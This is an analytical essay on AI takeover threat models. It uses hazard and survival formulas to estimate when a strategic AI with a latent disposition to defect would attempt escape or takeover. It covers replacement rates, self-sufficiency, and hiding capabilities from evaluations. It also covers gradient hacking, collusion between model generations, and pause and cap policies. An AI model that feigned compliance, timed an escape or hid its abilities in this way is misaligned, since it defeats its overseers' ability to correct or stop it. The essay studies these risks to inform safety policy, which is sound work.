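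Openings could become rarer as engineers find and fix weaknesses such as misconfigured servers. If no new weaknesses appeared, a steady search would produce something like Garwin's series, but new ones probably will appear. Suppose an AI's surroundings contain 100 weaknesses, engineers fix a fifth of the remainder every year, and new software adds five. The number falls quickly at first and then settles at 25, where five are fixed and five added each year. If the hazard is proportional to the number of weaknesses and starts at 1% a year, it levels off at 0.25%, and the chance of defection within a century is about 25%. Such security work is well worth doing, but by itself it would not keep lowering the hazard.

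Stronger infrastructure could make defection harder to carry out even after an AI has found an opening. Developers can guard model weights better, and operators of power grids and data centres can keep manual controls that no compromised system can reach. But growing AI capability, including progress towards self-sufficiency, creates real opportunities in situations where defection once had no chance of succeeding.

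Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of such a race, in which safety measures push the hazard down in proportion to 1/(1 + t)² while advancing technology pushes it up in proportion to (1 + t)^k. The total hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1, even though safety measures improve in the same way in both cases. So even if we know that safeguards get better every year, we can't tell whether total risk is bounded, or even whether the yearly rate is falling, without some estimate of how fast the danger they must contain is growing.

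### Whether anyone has shown the decline

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, objects to arguments of this type mainly because people tend to assume the decline in risk when their arguments depend on it. He criticizes the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. People usually think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and Thorstad points out that this reason suggests risk will be higher still in the future, so anyone who expects a fall has to explain what will reverse the trend.

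The decline must also come soon. At a risk of 20% a century, roughly what the pessimists he discusses believe, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries, 33% for five and 11% for ten. Delay also matters in Garwin's series, but over years rather than centuries. If the hazard of defection stays at 1% a year before it begins to fall by a fifth each year, every year of delay adds 0.01 to the total hazard. A delay of more than about five and a half years pushes total risk above a 10% limit.

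Thorstad then examines the proposed causes. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds that this lacks detail, and that the effects he can quantify are too small. For example, if all nations acted as one, a country with 5% of the world's people would be deciding for twenty times as many people, so it should value preventing catastrophe at most twenty times as much, whereas pessimists need risk to fall by several orders of magnitude.

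Thorstad thinks the best argument that risk will eventually fall is an economic one, which Leopold Aschenbrenner put forward in 2020. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety, and risk rises at first and then falls. Economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution, called the environmental Kuznets curve. Thorstad has two main doubts about the argument. Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, but most people who worry about engineered pathogens or misaligned AI think the source is technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety, but safety is a global public good, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

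Trammell and Aschenbrenner replied with a new model, which they believe is robust to his criticism. In it, better technology always raises the hazard directly, and a planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a parameter γ. When γ is above 1, the planner's spending on safety eventually makes the hazard fall exponentially, so its total is finite. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t and its total is infinite. When γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive constant. Their central estimate of γ, from the economics literature, is 1.5, which is in the range where the total is finite.

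The argument works for any discount rate, so the planner in this model doesn't have to care much about the distant future. This partly answers the worry that real governments are too impatient. The model also answers the complaint about consumption. But it assumes that one planner chooses optimally and that safety spending is effective enough for a richer society to lower the hazard without becoming poorer than before. If the second assumption fails, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero. Thorstad's example of asteroid defence shows how it could fail. Full protection would require technology for deflecting asteroids, and the same technology could direct one at Earth.

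Their own illustration also differs greatly from Garwin's. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly another twenty-five years, and in the long run falls by only about 0.4% a year under their formula. Civilization's chance of surviving forever is about 65%. They chose some of these values for clarity and don't offer the result as a forecast, but even with optimal policy the model leaves about a one in three chance of catastrophe.

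Applied to AI, the economic argument gives developers a reason to spend more on safety as they have more to lose, and some of that spending would probably lower the yearly hazard of defection. The argument works best when those who pay for safeguards would also bear the loss if the safeguards failed. But a company running an AI that would defect given the right opportunity would bear only a small part of the harm from a successful defection, and its competitors would gain if it slowed down to install better monitoring. Unless governments or agreements between companies make up the shortfall, spending on safety could rise every year and still be less than the planner in the economic model would choose.

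## The view that a strategic AI concentrates the danger in a few periods

If the hazard is constant or falls steadily, there is some chance of defection every year, and next year's chance is close to this year's. This pattern fits an AI that defects when it happens to encounter an unusual input. A planning AI, by contrast, makes no attempt in a year when it would almost surely fail, so its hazard that year is close to zero, however much it would gain by escaping human control. If its odds of success become good enough the following year, the hazard can rise to near certainty within months.

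An average yearly rate hides this concentration of risk. Suppose an AI does nothing for nineteen years and then, in the twentieth, makes an attempt with an 80% chance of success. A constant hazard of about 8% a year gives the same twenty-year total, but it implies a 55% chance of a successful defection in the first ten years, when the actual chance is zero, and greatly understates the risk in the twentieth. Developers would still need to maintain their safeguards throughout the first nineteen years, because those safeguards may be the only reason the AI's chance of success stays low for so long.

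People outside the AI don't know the date, so they still need a probability for each year. Suppose a forecaster is sure that an attempt will come and thinks it equally likely in any of the next twenty years. The hazard is 5% in the first year. If ten years pass without an attempt, only ten remain, so the hazard is 10% in the eleventh. If there is still no attempt, it reaches 20% in the sixteenth year and 100% in the twentieth. If an AI certainly has the disposition to defect and faces such a deadline, each year without an attempt raises the hazard for the next.

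### What makes the odds jump

An attempt can go wrong for the AI because people stop it, or because it works but destroys something the AI needs. Self-sufficiency reduces the second risk. While the AI still depends on human workers, a plan that kills them has almost no chance of lasting success, even if nobody can prevent it. Once machines can do the work, the same plan may have good odds, even though the AI's goals have not changed.

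Some of the danger comes earlier. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether models would fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, distinguishes escape from takeover. Some AIs might be content to copy themselves to an outside server and run there briefly while humans remain in charge. Others would find an attempt worthwhile only if it led to a full takeover. Escape could be easy while takeover remained very hard, so AIs with modest aims may act years before ambitious ones do.

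Opportunities can also be temporary. A war or a broken monitoring system might raise the odds that a defection succeeds for a few weeks. An AI that expects the odds to fall again has a reason to act during those weeks, even if it could hope for better odds in ten years.

### What waiting costs the AI

If waiting carried no risk, a strategic AI would wait until its odds of success stopped improving. *Can the AI afford to wait?* gives several reasons why waiting is risky. Training may change the AI's goal as a side effect. Developers may apply new alignment techniques, or drop the model for reasons unrelated to its conduct, such as a rival model overtaking it or the board firing the chief executive. People might not care whether one strange goal has replaced another, but the AI would lose its chance to achieve the original one.

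How fast training would change a hidden goal is uncertain. According to one theory, an AI that performs well only to protect itself gets the same scores whatever its goal is, so training does not push the goal to change. The essay argues that training would not hold the goal in place either, and may change it by accident. The AI might try to steer its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Unless it learned to do this before it became strong enough to attempt a takeover, its first attempt would still be hurried. The essay speculates that training threatens the AI's goal more than cancellation does. The AI can do less about cancellation, however, so waiting always carries at least that risk.

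Carlsmith points out that surviving one round of training may not be enough. In his example, OpenAI's controls ensure that GPT-6 can never escape, but GPT-8 can escape two years later. GPT-6 gains from feigning good behaviour only if GPT-8 ends up with a goal like its own. GPT-6 might help train GPT-7, but it would have to know how to shape GPT-7's goals and get the chance to do so despite being monitored. GPT-7 would then have to do the same for GPT-8. If each step had a 50% chance of preserving the goal, both would succeed only a quarter of the time.

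An AI's goals may also be too short-term for a long wait. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to scheme for that escape. Many discussions assume goals that value the far future as much as the present, such as controlling distant galaxies millions of years from now. Carlsmith finds the arguments for expecting such goals fairly weak, but he adds that a model needs only enough patience to wait for its opportunity, which could come sooner if AI progresses quickly.

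The *replacement rate* combines the outside threats. It is the yearly chance that developers retire a model or retrain it so that its present goals no longer have influence. *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggests that an AI would weigh the decay of its goal against the improvement in its odds. This implies a best time to act, which the essay doesn't calculate.

### When the AI would act

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates a simpler case. The AI earns one unit of reward per period, and people shut it down with a fixed probability each period. At any time it can make a one-time sacrifice of reward to seize control, which always works and ends the risk of shutdown. Suppose it values the next period's reward at 99% of this period's and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period. Complying forever is then worth about 50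 units to it, and seizing control is worth about 99 units before subtracting the sacrifice. So it would seize control if the sacrifice were less than about 49 units. An AI that valued the next period's reward at 90% of this period's and faced a 10% chance of shutdown would sacrifice only about 3.7 units.

Nothing in this model changes with time, so the AI acts at once or never. That is very different from a steady risk of 1% a year. But the AI in the model is certain to succeed, which removes its main reason to wait. Saklakov acknowledges in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved the AI's odds or reduced what it would lose by acting.

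The following illustration adds improving odds. Its numbers are not estimates. Let the chance that an attempt succeeds, if the AI makes it t years from now, be

p(t) = 1 − e^(−gt)

where g sets how fast the odds improve. At g = 0.1, they are about 10% after one year, 39% after five and 63% after ten. Let δ be the replacement rate, so the AI is still there after t years with probability e^(−δt). It gets one attempt and cares only about whether that attempt succeeds. It therefore chooses the t that makes e^(−δt) × p(t) as large as possible.

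Waiting a little longer adds to the odds at a rate p′, the yearly increase in p. It also puts the current odds at risk, which costs δ × p. The best moment comes when the gain and the cost are equal:

p′/p = δ

In words, the AI waits while its odds are growing by a larger fraction per year than the replacement rate, and acts when the two are equal. For this curve p′ = g(1 − p), so at the moment of the attempt

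p = g/(g + δ)

and the wait is ln(1 + g/δ)/g years. The table uses g = 0.1. Total risk is the chance that the AI lasts until its chosen date, multiplied by the chance that the attempt then succeeds.

| Replacement rate δ | Wait before the attempt | Chance the AI lasts that long | Odds of success when it acts | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 1.8 years | 40% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.2 a year | 4.1 years | 44% | 33% | 15% |
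| 0.1 a year | 6.9 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.05 a year | 11 years | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| 0.02 a year | 18 years | 70% | 83% | 58% |

At a replacement rate of 0.2, the AI defects early, and two thirds of its attempts fail. At 0.02, it can wait eighteen years, until an attempt has an 83% chance of success. In each case the hazard is zero until the date the AI chooses, and all the danger falls on that date.

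The total risk depends only on the ratio of g to δ. If the odds improved twice as fast and developers also replaced models twice as fast, the attempt would come in half the time, but the total risk would be the same. If the odds improved faster and the replacement rate stayed at 0.2, the attempt would come after about three and a half years and the total risk would rise from 15% to 25%. An adequate replacement rate may therefore become too low if progress speeds up.

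The result also depends on how the odds grow. Here they improve quickly at first and then level off, which produces a compromise date. If they instead started at 1% and grew by a constant 15% a year, there would be no compromise date. At a replacement rate of 10%, the AI would wait until that growth stopped. At 20%, it would act immediately, with a 1% chance of success, because each year of waiting would lose it more than it gained. Weak AIs with poor prospects may therefore be in the greatest hurry. An AI that expects competitors with other goals to overtake it also loses by waiting, even if nobody replaces it.

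Self-sufficiency could sharpen the AI's choice between acting now and waiting. Suppose an attempt would have a 5% chance of success for the next fifteen years, then an 80% chance once machines can maintain themselves. At a replacement rate of 0.1, the AI has a 22% chance of lasting that long, so waiting gives it about an 18% chance of success, and it waits. At a rate of 0.2, waiting gives it only about a 4% chance, so it acts now. The AI switches from waiting to acting at a rate of about 0.18. Near that rate, a small change in how often developers replace models can move the attempt by fifteen years.

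In Saklakov's model, people who expect the AI to attack have a reason to shut it down first, which gives the AI more reason to attack. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists if the AI loses nothing by attacking. But the proof assumes that both sides know each other's incentives, and a developer worried about a latent disposition to defect doesn't know whether the AI has one. The developer may well leave a dangerous model running or retire a harmless one.

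### Reckless attempts and rational timing

The first AIs able to threaten people might be bad at judging when to act. In the comments on *Can the AI afford to wait?*, one reader objects that the essay assumes too much rationality in a barely capable AI. This reader expects some systems to try to break out early whether or not that makes sense, and others to wait too long. Another thinks premature attacks are extremely likely if the usual assumptions about dangerous AI are right, mostly because the AIs would be overconfident.

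A third commenter replies that a system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity should already think quite rationally, and that reckless attempts would come earlier, from weaker systems. The first reader accepts that such an AI would be rational in its general understanding of the world, but doubts that this extends to how it relates to its own values and future selves, because training may never have selected for competence there.

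In the illustration, that doubt matters because the date depends on what the AI believes about its own replacement. Suppose the true replacement rate is 0.02 but the AI believes it is 0.2. It acts after four years instead of eighteen, when its chance of success is 33%, and the total risk falls from 58% to about 31%. Now suppose the true rate is 0.2 and the AI believes it is 0.02. It plans to wait eighteen years, but developers almost always replace it first, so the total risk is only about 2%. Both mistakes lower the AI's chances, because any departure from the best date does, but acting too early leaves much more risk than waiting too long.

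The third commenter's 5% threshold is a guess, but the two stages seem plausible. If they do occur, failed attempts by weaker systems could warn people before a careful system appears. But those attempts would be poor evidence about when the careful system will act, because a system that attacks when it has no real chance of success follows a different rule.

### When compliance is worth more than a gamble

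The illustration so far assumes that an AI gains nothing by complying. Another commenter on the essay thinks we shouldn't expect takeover by default, at least while AIs are near human level. An AI would have something to lose by defecting, because it could instead trade with people, seek legal rights, or argue openly for its values, and its writings might keep their influence even after developers had deleted it.

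Suppose the AI values successful defection at 1, failed defection at 0, and continued compliance at v, where v is between 0 and 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected value of p, so the AI complies while p is below v. If p never exceeds v, the AI never attempts to defect, however long it runs. It is still disposed to defect if the right opportunity comes, but its hazard stays at zero unless p or v changes enough for p to exceed v.

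If v is 0.5 and security keeps the AI's best possible odds at 40%, the total risk is zero. If security is only somewhat weaker and the odds can approach 60%, with g = 0.1 and δ = 0.02 as before, the AI acts after about thirty-six years and the total risk is about 28%. This assumes that the AI collects the value of compliance steadily while it runs. A strategic AI can therefore look completely safe right up to the threshold, and a measured hazard of zero does not show how near the threshold is.

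If the odds of success can reach 100%, a good life under human control only delays the attempt. The AI then acts when p = (g + δv)/(g + δ). At v = 0.5 and a replacement rate of δ = 0.2, it waits eleven years instead of four, and the total risk falls from 15% to about 7%. At a replacement rate of 0.02, it waits twenty-five years instead of eighteen, but the risk falls only from 58% to 56%. Making compliance attractive works much better when developers also replace models often, because the AI is then more likely to be replaced during the delay.

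How large v is depends on the AI's goal. Carlsmith compares two models that care about paperclips. The first wants to make as many as possible, and expects to make 10^70 after a takeover but only a dozen otherwise before its trainers catch and modify it. Its v is practically zero, so almost any chance of success justifies scheming. The second wants to make at least one paperclip. A takeover would give it a galaxy's worth of spares and inspection equipment, but these add very little value beyond the first paperclip, so v is close to one and a risky plan isn't worth it. Carlsmith thinks people often move too quickly from "power would help with this goal" to "the AI will try to seize power", since many humans could do more as president and most of them never run.

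He also notes that success may be worth less than it looks. A model at a second-tier company might expect a general AI uprising in a few years, after which many AIs would compete for power and it would get a small share or none. Expecting less from success makes compliance relatively more valuable and so raises v. It remains uncertain whether trained models will have goals that a modest amount of power can satisfy, and nobody can yet measure a model's v.

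### Waiting for a later generation

A model too weak to defect successfully might still wait for a successor that can. Alignment researchers disagree about whether this is realistic. Some expect a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and already deployed, with no single decisive day. They expect a tendency to act covertly to grow or shrink gradually between generations, so that people can observe it well before AI far surpasses humans. They don't expect one generation to develop that tendency, care only about taking over the world, identify with later models and keep quiet until one of them is strong enough.

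The reply is to suppose that all scheming AIs are perfectly allied. A model that doesn't mind whether it or a later model takes over can wait for several generations. Suppose also that schemers can reliably avoid detection above some level of capability, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers can then study only schemers below the first level, and must hope that what they learn still holds at the second. The schemers they catch may differ in important ways from those they miss. Just below the first level, researchers also can't tell whether a method has removed the scheming or taught the model to hide it better.

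The more optimistic side accepts that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but still expects useful insights from present and upcoming models, even if they show that the problem is getting worse. The other side agrees that researchers can probably study schemers in advance, but worries that they may have little time and few distinct models to examine. One suggestion is to create schemers whose goals are not allied, since these would be more willing to take risks or accept deals.

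Replacing models quickly protects people only if the new models have different goals. In the illustration, suppose developers replace a model at a rate of 0.2 a year, but each successor inherits its prospects and has a 90% chance of sharing its goals. Only one replacement in ten then ends the pursuit of those goals, so the effective rate is 0.02 a year. The wait rises from four years to eighteen, and the chance that some model with these goals succeeds rises from 15% to 58%.

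Carlsmith considers whether AI models with different goals might make a deal. For example, GPT-6 could insert a hidden weakness into some code for GPT-8 to use in its escape, expecting a share of the power in return. But GPT-8 may not exist yet, and once it does, it can use the weakness without sharing any power. Some theorists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that AIs able to predict each other's reasoning well enough could keep such bargains anyway. Carlsmith thinks they assume too quickly that the relevant AIs will be that capable. He isn't sure this holds for neural networks only somewhat smarter than people, in a world that humans still control.

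The other way needs no deal, because two models with similar architectures and training data may end up with similar values. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be at least much closer to GPT-8's than to those of a given human, and he finds this one of the most worrying possibilities. He adds that different training can shape motivations strongly, so the two models' values might also diverge more than human values do. This second route seems more plausible than the first, since it doesn't depend on a later model keeping a promise.

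### How dependence on people could end

The AI will probably become less dependent on people in stages, rather than becoming self-sufficient on a single date. Three papers from 2026 examine what happens to its incentives during those stages.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) treats humanity and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The AI produces at full capacity only if people receive enough to keep their labour and institutions going. Otherwise it produces a fraction of its full output, and that fraction measures its independence. If the AI doesn't care about people, it will give them at most what their cooperation adds to its output. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and need no more than that to keep working. A bargain can then benefit both sides only while the AI would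 lose more than 10% of its output without them. This stops being true when the AI reaches 90% independence, before it is fully self-sufficient.

This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because greater capability increases both what the AI gains from human help and what it produces without it by the same proportion. People also have leverage from the losses they can impose if bargaining fails, but these losses matter less as the AI's output grows. Mohseni also finds a problem with evaluations. If people would halt any highly capable AI, and such AIs are not too common, then every capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities whenever hiding them is easy enough, whether or not it is aligned. The AI might then learn of an opening before people do.

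Mohseni acknowledges that the model assumes, rather than proves, that AI's independence and bargaining power rise with its capability. New kinds of human work might keep AI dependent. A further result, that AI would need to be almost perfectly aligned as it becomes more capable, holds only if its goals are insatiable. The model also shows when a mutually beneficial bargain stops being possible, but not when an AI would defect. Losing the bargain removes one reason for restraint, but the AI might simply offer people worse terms instead of attacking.

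Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that any AI system makes plans. They model families of AI systems that spread through deployment and occasionally suffer a failure that hits every member at once. People then help to restore the families, favouring those that have been useful. Helping people slows an AI family's growth somewhat in normal times, but gets it more help recovering from such a failure. Natural selection can therefore favour helpful behaviour, as long as people can tell which systems deserve restoring and the systems can't restore themselves.

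The insurance people provide by restoring AI systems after a failure loses its value well before those systems can restore themselves equally well. Suppose a shared failure comes in 2% of training cycles and helping uses a tenth of a system's resources. If people judge perfectly and restoration is the only reward they give, selection favours helpful behaviour about 20% of the time. Once an AI family can restore itself a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no helpful behaviour. Alignment that people enforce by restricting which systems may spread can also erode after the restrictions end, because selection again favours the systems that grow fastest.

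If AI systems depend completely on people to recover from failures, that dependence does protect people. A shrinking human population restores fewer AI systems, so the AI population collapses after the next failures and people recover. Under the model's assumptions, the human population then can't fall to zero. If AI systems can restore themselves well enough, either side may prosper. People won out within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point. In one run, five early failures held AI back long enough for helpful behaviour to take hold. In another, with only one early failure, AI grew too fast and people declined towards extinction. Much of the outcome was settled in the first generation.

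The paper is weakest in linking AI behaviour to human survival. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow and that all other AI activity makes it shrink, without modelling how. Their process also works through competition over many training cycles, which could change which dispositions are common by the time an opportunity comes but does little to explain when a strategic AI would take it.

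Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that growing independence could make conflict less likely. An advanced AI might become independent without ever attacking, by patiently building its own industry away from Earth, for example on Mars, over several decades or a century. At first it would need precision parts and capital from Earth, so a fight would do it serious harm. Later, people would have less power to shut it down and Earth's resources would matter less to it, so it would have less reason to fight.

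Potapov builds on Saklakov's model but makes the argument only in words. Saklakov's formula shows what conditions the argument needs. Suppose again that the AI values each period at 99% of the one before. At first, it faces a 1% risk of shutdown per period and would lose 60 units by attacking. It would accept a loss of at most 49, so it cooperates. At the end, when people can no longer shut it down, it gains nothing by attacking and still cooperates. But if halfway through the shutdown risk has fallen to 0.5% and the loss from attacking to 20 units, the AI attacks, because it would now accept a loss of up to 32.

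Potapov's peaceful outcome therefore requires the risk of shutdown to fall early enough, relative to the losses from conflict, that no such window opens. People would have to give up their power over the AI while it still needed them, without being able to verify its goals. Potapov acknowledges that both sides may be unable to commit credibly to cooperation. Even with no risk of shutdown, an AI that could always use more resources for its goals might have reason to take Earth's. Saklakov's formula leaves out this motive.

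## The view that patience only has to outlast the model

A model that would defect given the right opportunity may never get one before its developers switch it off. People who find this reassuring think the risk shouldn't be added up over a century, because nobody will run the same model for that long. Companies tend to replace a model within a few years, so its restraint only has to last until then. While it behaves well, researchers can look for the disposition to defect and learn how to keep it out of the next model.

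The survival formula shows how long a service life is safe. Let r be the total risk people will accept from one model, and let h be a constant yearly hazard. The chance of defection reaches r when 1 − e^(−hT) = r. Solving for T gives

T = −ln(1 − r)/h

The *tolerable exposure time* is the longest the model can run before its cumulative risk passes the accepted level. At a hazard of 1% a year and an accepted risk of 5%, it is −ln(1 − 0.05)/0.01, or about five years.

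| Hazard rate | Accepted risk 1% | Accepted risk 5% | Accepted risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 10 years | 51 years | 105 years |
| 1% a year | 1 year | 5.1 years | 10.5 years |
| 5% a year | 2.4 months | 12 months | 2.1 years |
| 20% a year | 18 days | 3 months | 6 months |

If there is only a 50% chance that the model has the disposition, the overall risk takes ten and a half years, rather than five, to reach 5%, because the risk from a model that does have the disposition must reach 10%.

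Developers rarely know when they will retire a model. If they retire models at a constant rate δ, the chance that a model defects before retirement is h/(h + δ). To keep that chance within 5%, the retirement rate must be at least nineteen times the hazard h. At a hazard of 1% a year, models could stay in service for at most a little over five years on average. Both formulas take h as given, but a strategic AI that expects to be replaced may attempt to defect sooner.

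A retired model's replacement also has to be less likely to defect. Suppose a company runs six models in a row for five years each, all with a hazard of 1% a year. Each model has a 4.9% chance of defecting, which looks acceptable, but the chance that at least one defects over the thirty years is 26%, the same as for one model that runs throughout. If each model instead has half the hazard of the one before, the thirty-year total is about 9.4%, and it never rises above about 9.5% however many models follow. Most of the benefit of replacing models comes from what people learn while the current one is behaving well.

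### State hazard and step hazard

Gan's distinction between the danger of using a model and the danger of training a stronger one comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The danger of use, called *state hazard*, builds up for as long as the model runs. The danger of training a stronger model, called *step hazard*, depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. A lab that takes twice as long to make the same progress doubles the months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless it learns something in the extra time.

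State hazard is the chance that the current model acts on a latent disposition to defect in a given month. Step hazard is the chance that the next model turns out worse. Retiring a model ends its state hazard, but a company that replaces it with a stronger model takes on a new step hazard and then a new state hazard, which may be greater.

Gan's model follows AI development from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. A lab divides its computing power among customers, research to make models stronger, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model as well as the current one:

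monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, and a year cuts it by about 64%.

During a pause, as Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains, step hazard stops while state hazard continues and falls as knowledge grows. Whether a short pause is worthwhile depends on three quantities:

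hazard saved per month of pause = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the model that keeps running during the pause. At the start of Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so with m at 0.086, a month of pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117. Near the end, the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead, so from about month 16 of an 18-month development period, pausing at the usual level of safety research adds more hazard than it removes. If research produces no safety knowledge, m is zero and the pause only adds hazard.

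A quiet period does not reduce risk by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a running model has a hazard of 0.01 a year and that the models after it carry a total hazard of 0.5. If a year's delay cuts the later hazard by a tenth, it removes 0.05 and adds 0.01. If it cuts the later hazard by only a hundredth, it removes 0.005 and still adds 0.01, so the total hazard rises. The case for waiting therefore depends on research results that nobody can promise.

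Knowledge may also fail to carry over from weak models to strong ones. In Gan's main scenario, all of it carries over, and a twelve-month pause works best at the very start. In another version, half the knowledge loses its value over the development period, while stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive. The best time to pause is then about month nine, but pausing at the start still achieves most of the benefit. It cuts the chance of catastrophe by 45 percentage points, compared with 48 for the later date.

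### How Gan's 75% becomes 8%

In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A regulator wants to cap the hazard at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6% each, and can accept at most a year of delay before a foreign rival catches up. Without any safety research, the strongest model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap by the end. Getting below the cap requires halving that hazard nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research.

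Gan's solution is for the lab to spend twelve months entirely on safety research, with no progress in capability, and then follow the original full-speed schedule a year late. The lab's computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule then needs only an eighth of it instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research until development finishes in month 30.

This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% if safety research is 0.69 times as productive as in the main scenario, the lowest productivity at which the policy stays under the cap. At the main scenario's productivity, the chance is 2%. Under the policy, customers get no service for thirty months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Below 0.57 times the main scenario's productivity, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

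The cap alone gives much less protection. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month for all thirty months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The risk falls to 8% because the year of research keeps the hazard far below the cap for most of the period.

The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example", along with a 40% risk if outside assessors limited each company's risk while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a twelve-month pause and works backwards to find how productive safety research would have to be. The 8.3% a month comes from that calculation, and nobody has measured it. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers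 with median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan reruns the scenario with lower starting risks but tightens the cap in the same proportion, which is the only reason the required productivity doesn't change.

Gan also stops counting hazard when development finishes, on the assumption that the final AI, if still under control, can help align its successors. But a latent disposition to defect could outlast that date. Under the 8% policy, the hazard reaches the cap just as development ends. Half of it is step hazard, which then stops. The rest is state hazard, which continues while the model is in use, and people will presumably want to use it. If safety research continues at its usual level, Gan's formulas imply a further 19% chance of catastrophe in the model's first year of use. At the main scenario's research productivity, the figure is about 2%. So if research turns out to be hard, the policy may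 be much less safe than it looks.

Companies may not take more time even when doing so would benefit them. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing labs finish in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interests would extend development to 69 months. Each lab gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

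### What a monthly cap allows

Under the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% a month, a single company could still run a risk of about 11% a year. Three companies at the cap would have a combined cumulative hazard of 0.36 over a year, which is a risk of about 30%. If the tolerable total risk is 5%, one company could run at the cap for about five months, and three could do so for about seven weeks.

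The AI Futures Project calls this threshold of 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour. It still doubts that companies could easily stay within the threshold while AI was improving very quickly. The cap could be a large improvement on a 75% risk as an emergency limit for a short and dangerous period, but a permanent cap at that level would use up almost any reasonable risk budget within a year. It therefore makes sense only with a deadline for reducing the monthly risk much further.

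### One inherited disposition or a new draw each time

Whether quick replacement helps also depends on where each new model's disposition comes from. Successors might inherit it through similar training or with the old model's help. The AI Futures Project worries that an AI used for AI research could align the next model to itself, and proposes to delay this by allowing only models at least nine months old to be used for such research. Alternatively, each training run might have its own independent chance of producing a model that would defect.

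This example compares the two. There is a 10% chance that a model has the disposition, and one that does defects at a hazard of 20% a year. Developers replace the model every year for thirty years.

If every successor inherits the first model's disposition to defect or not, the total risk is 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.2 × 30)), or about 10%. Further generations cannot raise it above 10%, because there is a 90% chance that no model in the line would defect.

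If each generation is an independent draw, its risk for the year is 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 1.8%. The chance that all thirty generations pass without a defection is 0.982^30, or about 58%, so the total risk is about 42%.

| Generations of one year | Inherited disposition | Fresh draw each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 17% |
| 30 | 10% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | 84% |

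Fresh draws are riskier in the long run because a company that keeps drawing new models eventually draws a bad one. Faster replacement increases the risk. Over the same thirty years, three models that each run for a decade give a total risk of 24%, compared with 42% for thirty models that each run for a year. Most of the risk from a bad model with a 20% yearly hazard falls in its first few years, so retiring it early removes less risk than the extra draws add. This reverses the usual advice to replace models often, but only for an AI whose hazard is constant from its first day. A strategic AI that needs years before an attempt is worthwhile poses less danger if developers remove it early.

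The comparison changes again if developers get better at avoiding bad draws, meaning models that would defect given the right opportunity. If they lower the chance of a bad draw by a fifth with each generation, starting from 10%, the thirty-year risk falls from 42% to about 9%. If models inherit their disposition from earlier ones, better training methods help only if developers break the inheritance, for example by retraining from scratch without the old model's help. Taking a new draw this way is an excellent choice if the company has evidence that the current line of models is bad, but a poor one if the line is probably fine.

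Real models are likely to fall somewhere between these cases. In this example, the total risk passes a tolerance of 5% within three and a half years if successors inherit the disposition, and in the third year if they don't.

### When a model changes during use

All these calculations treat the chance of a bad disposition as fixed when a model is deployed. The AI safety group Redwood Research argues in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that an AI with largely benign motives at the start could develop dangerous ones while it is in use. Redwood considers this the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models. A model that changes this way has nothing to hide when its developers test it, whereas one that is already deceptive has to fool them throughout training and testing.

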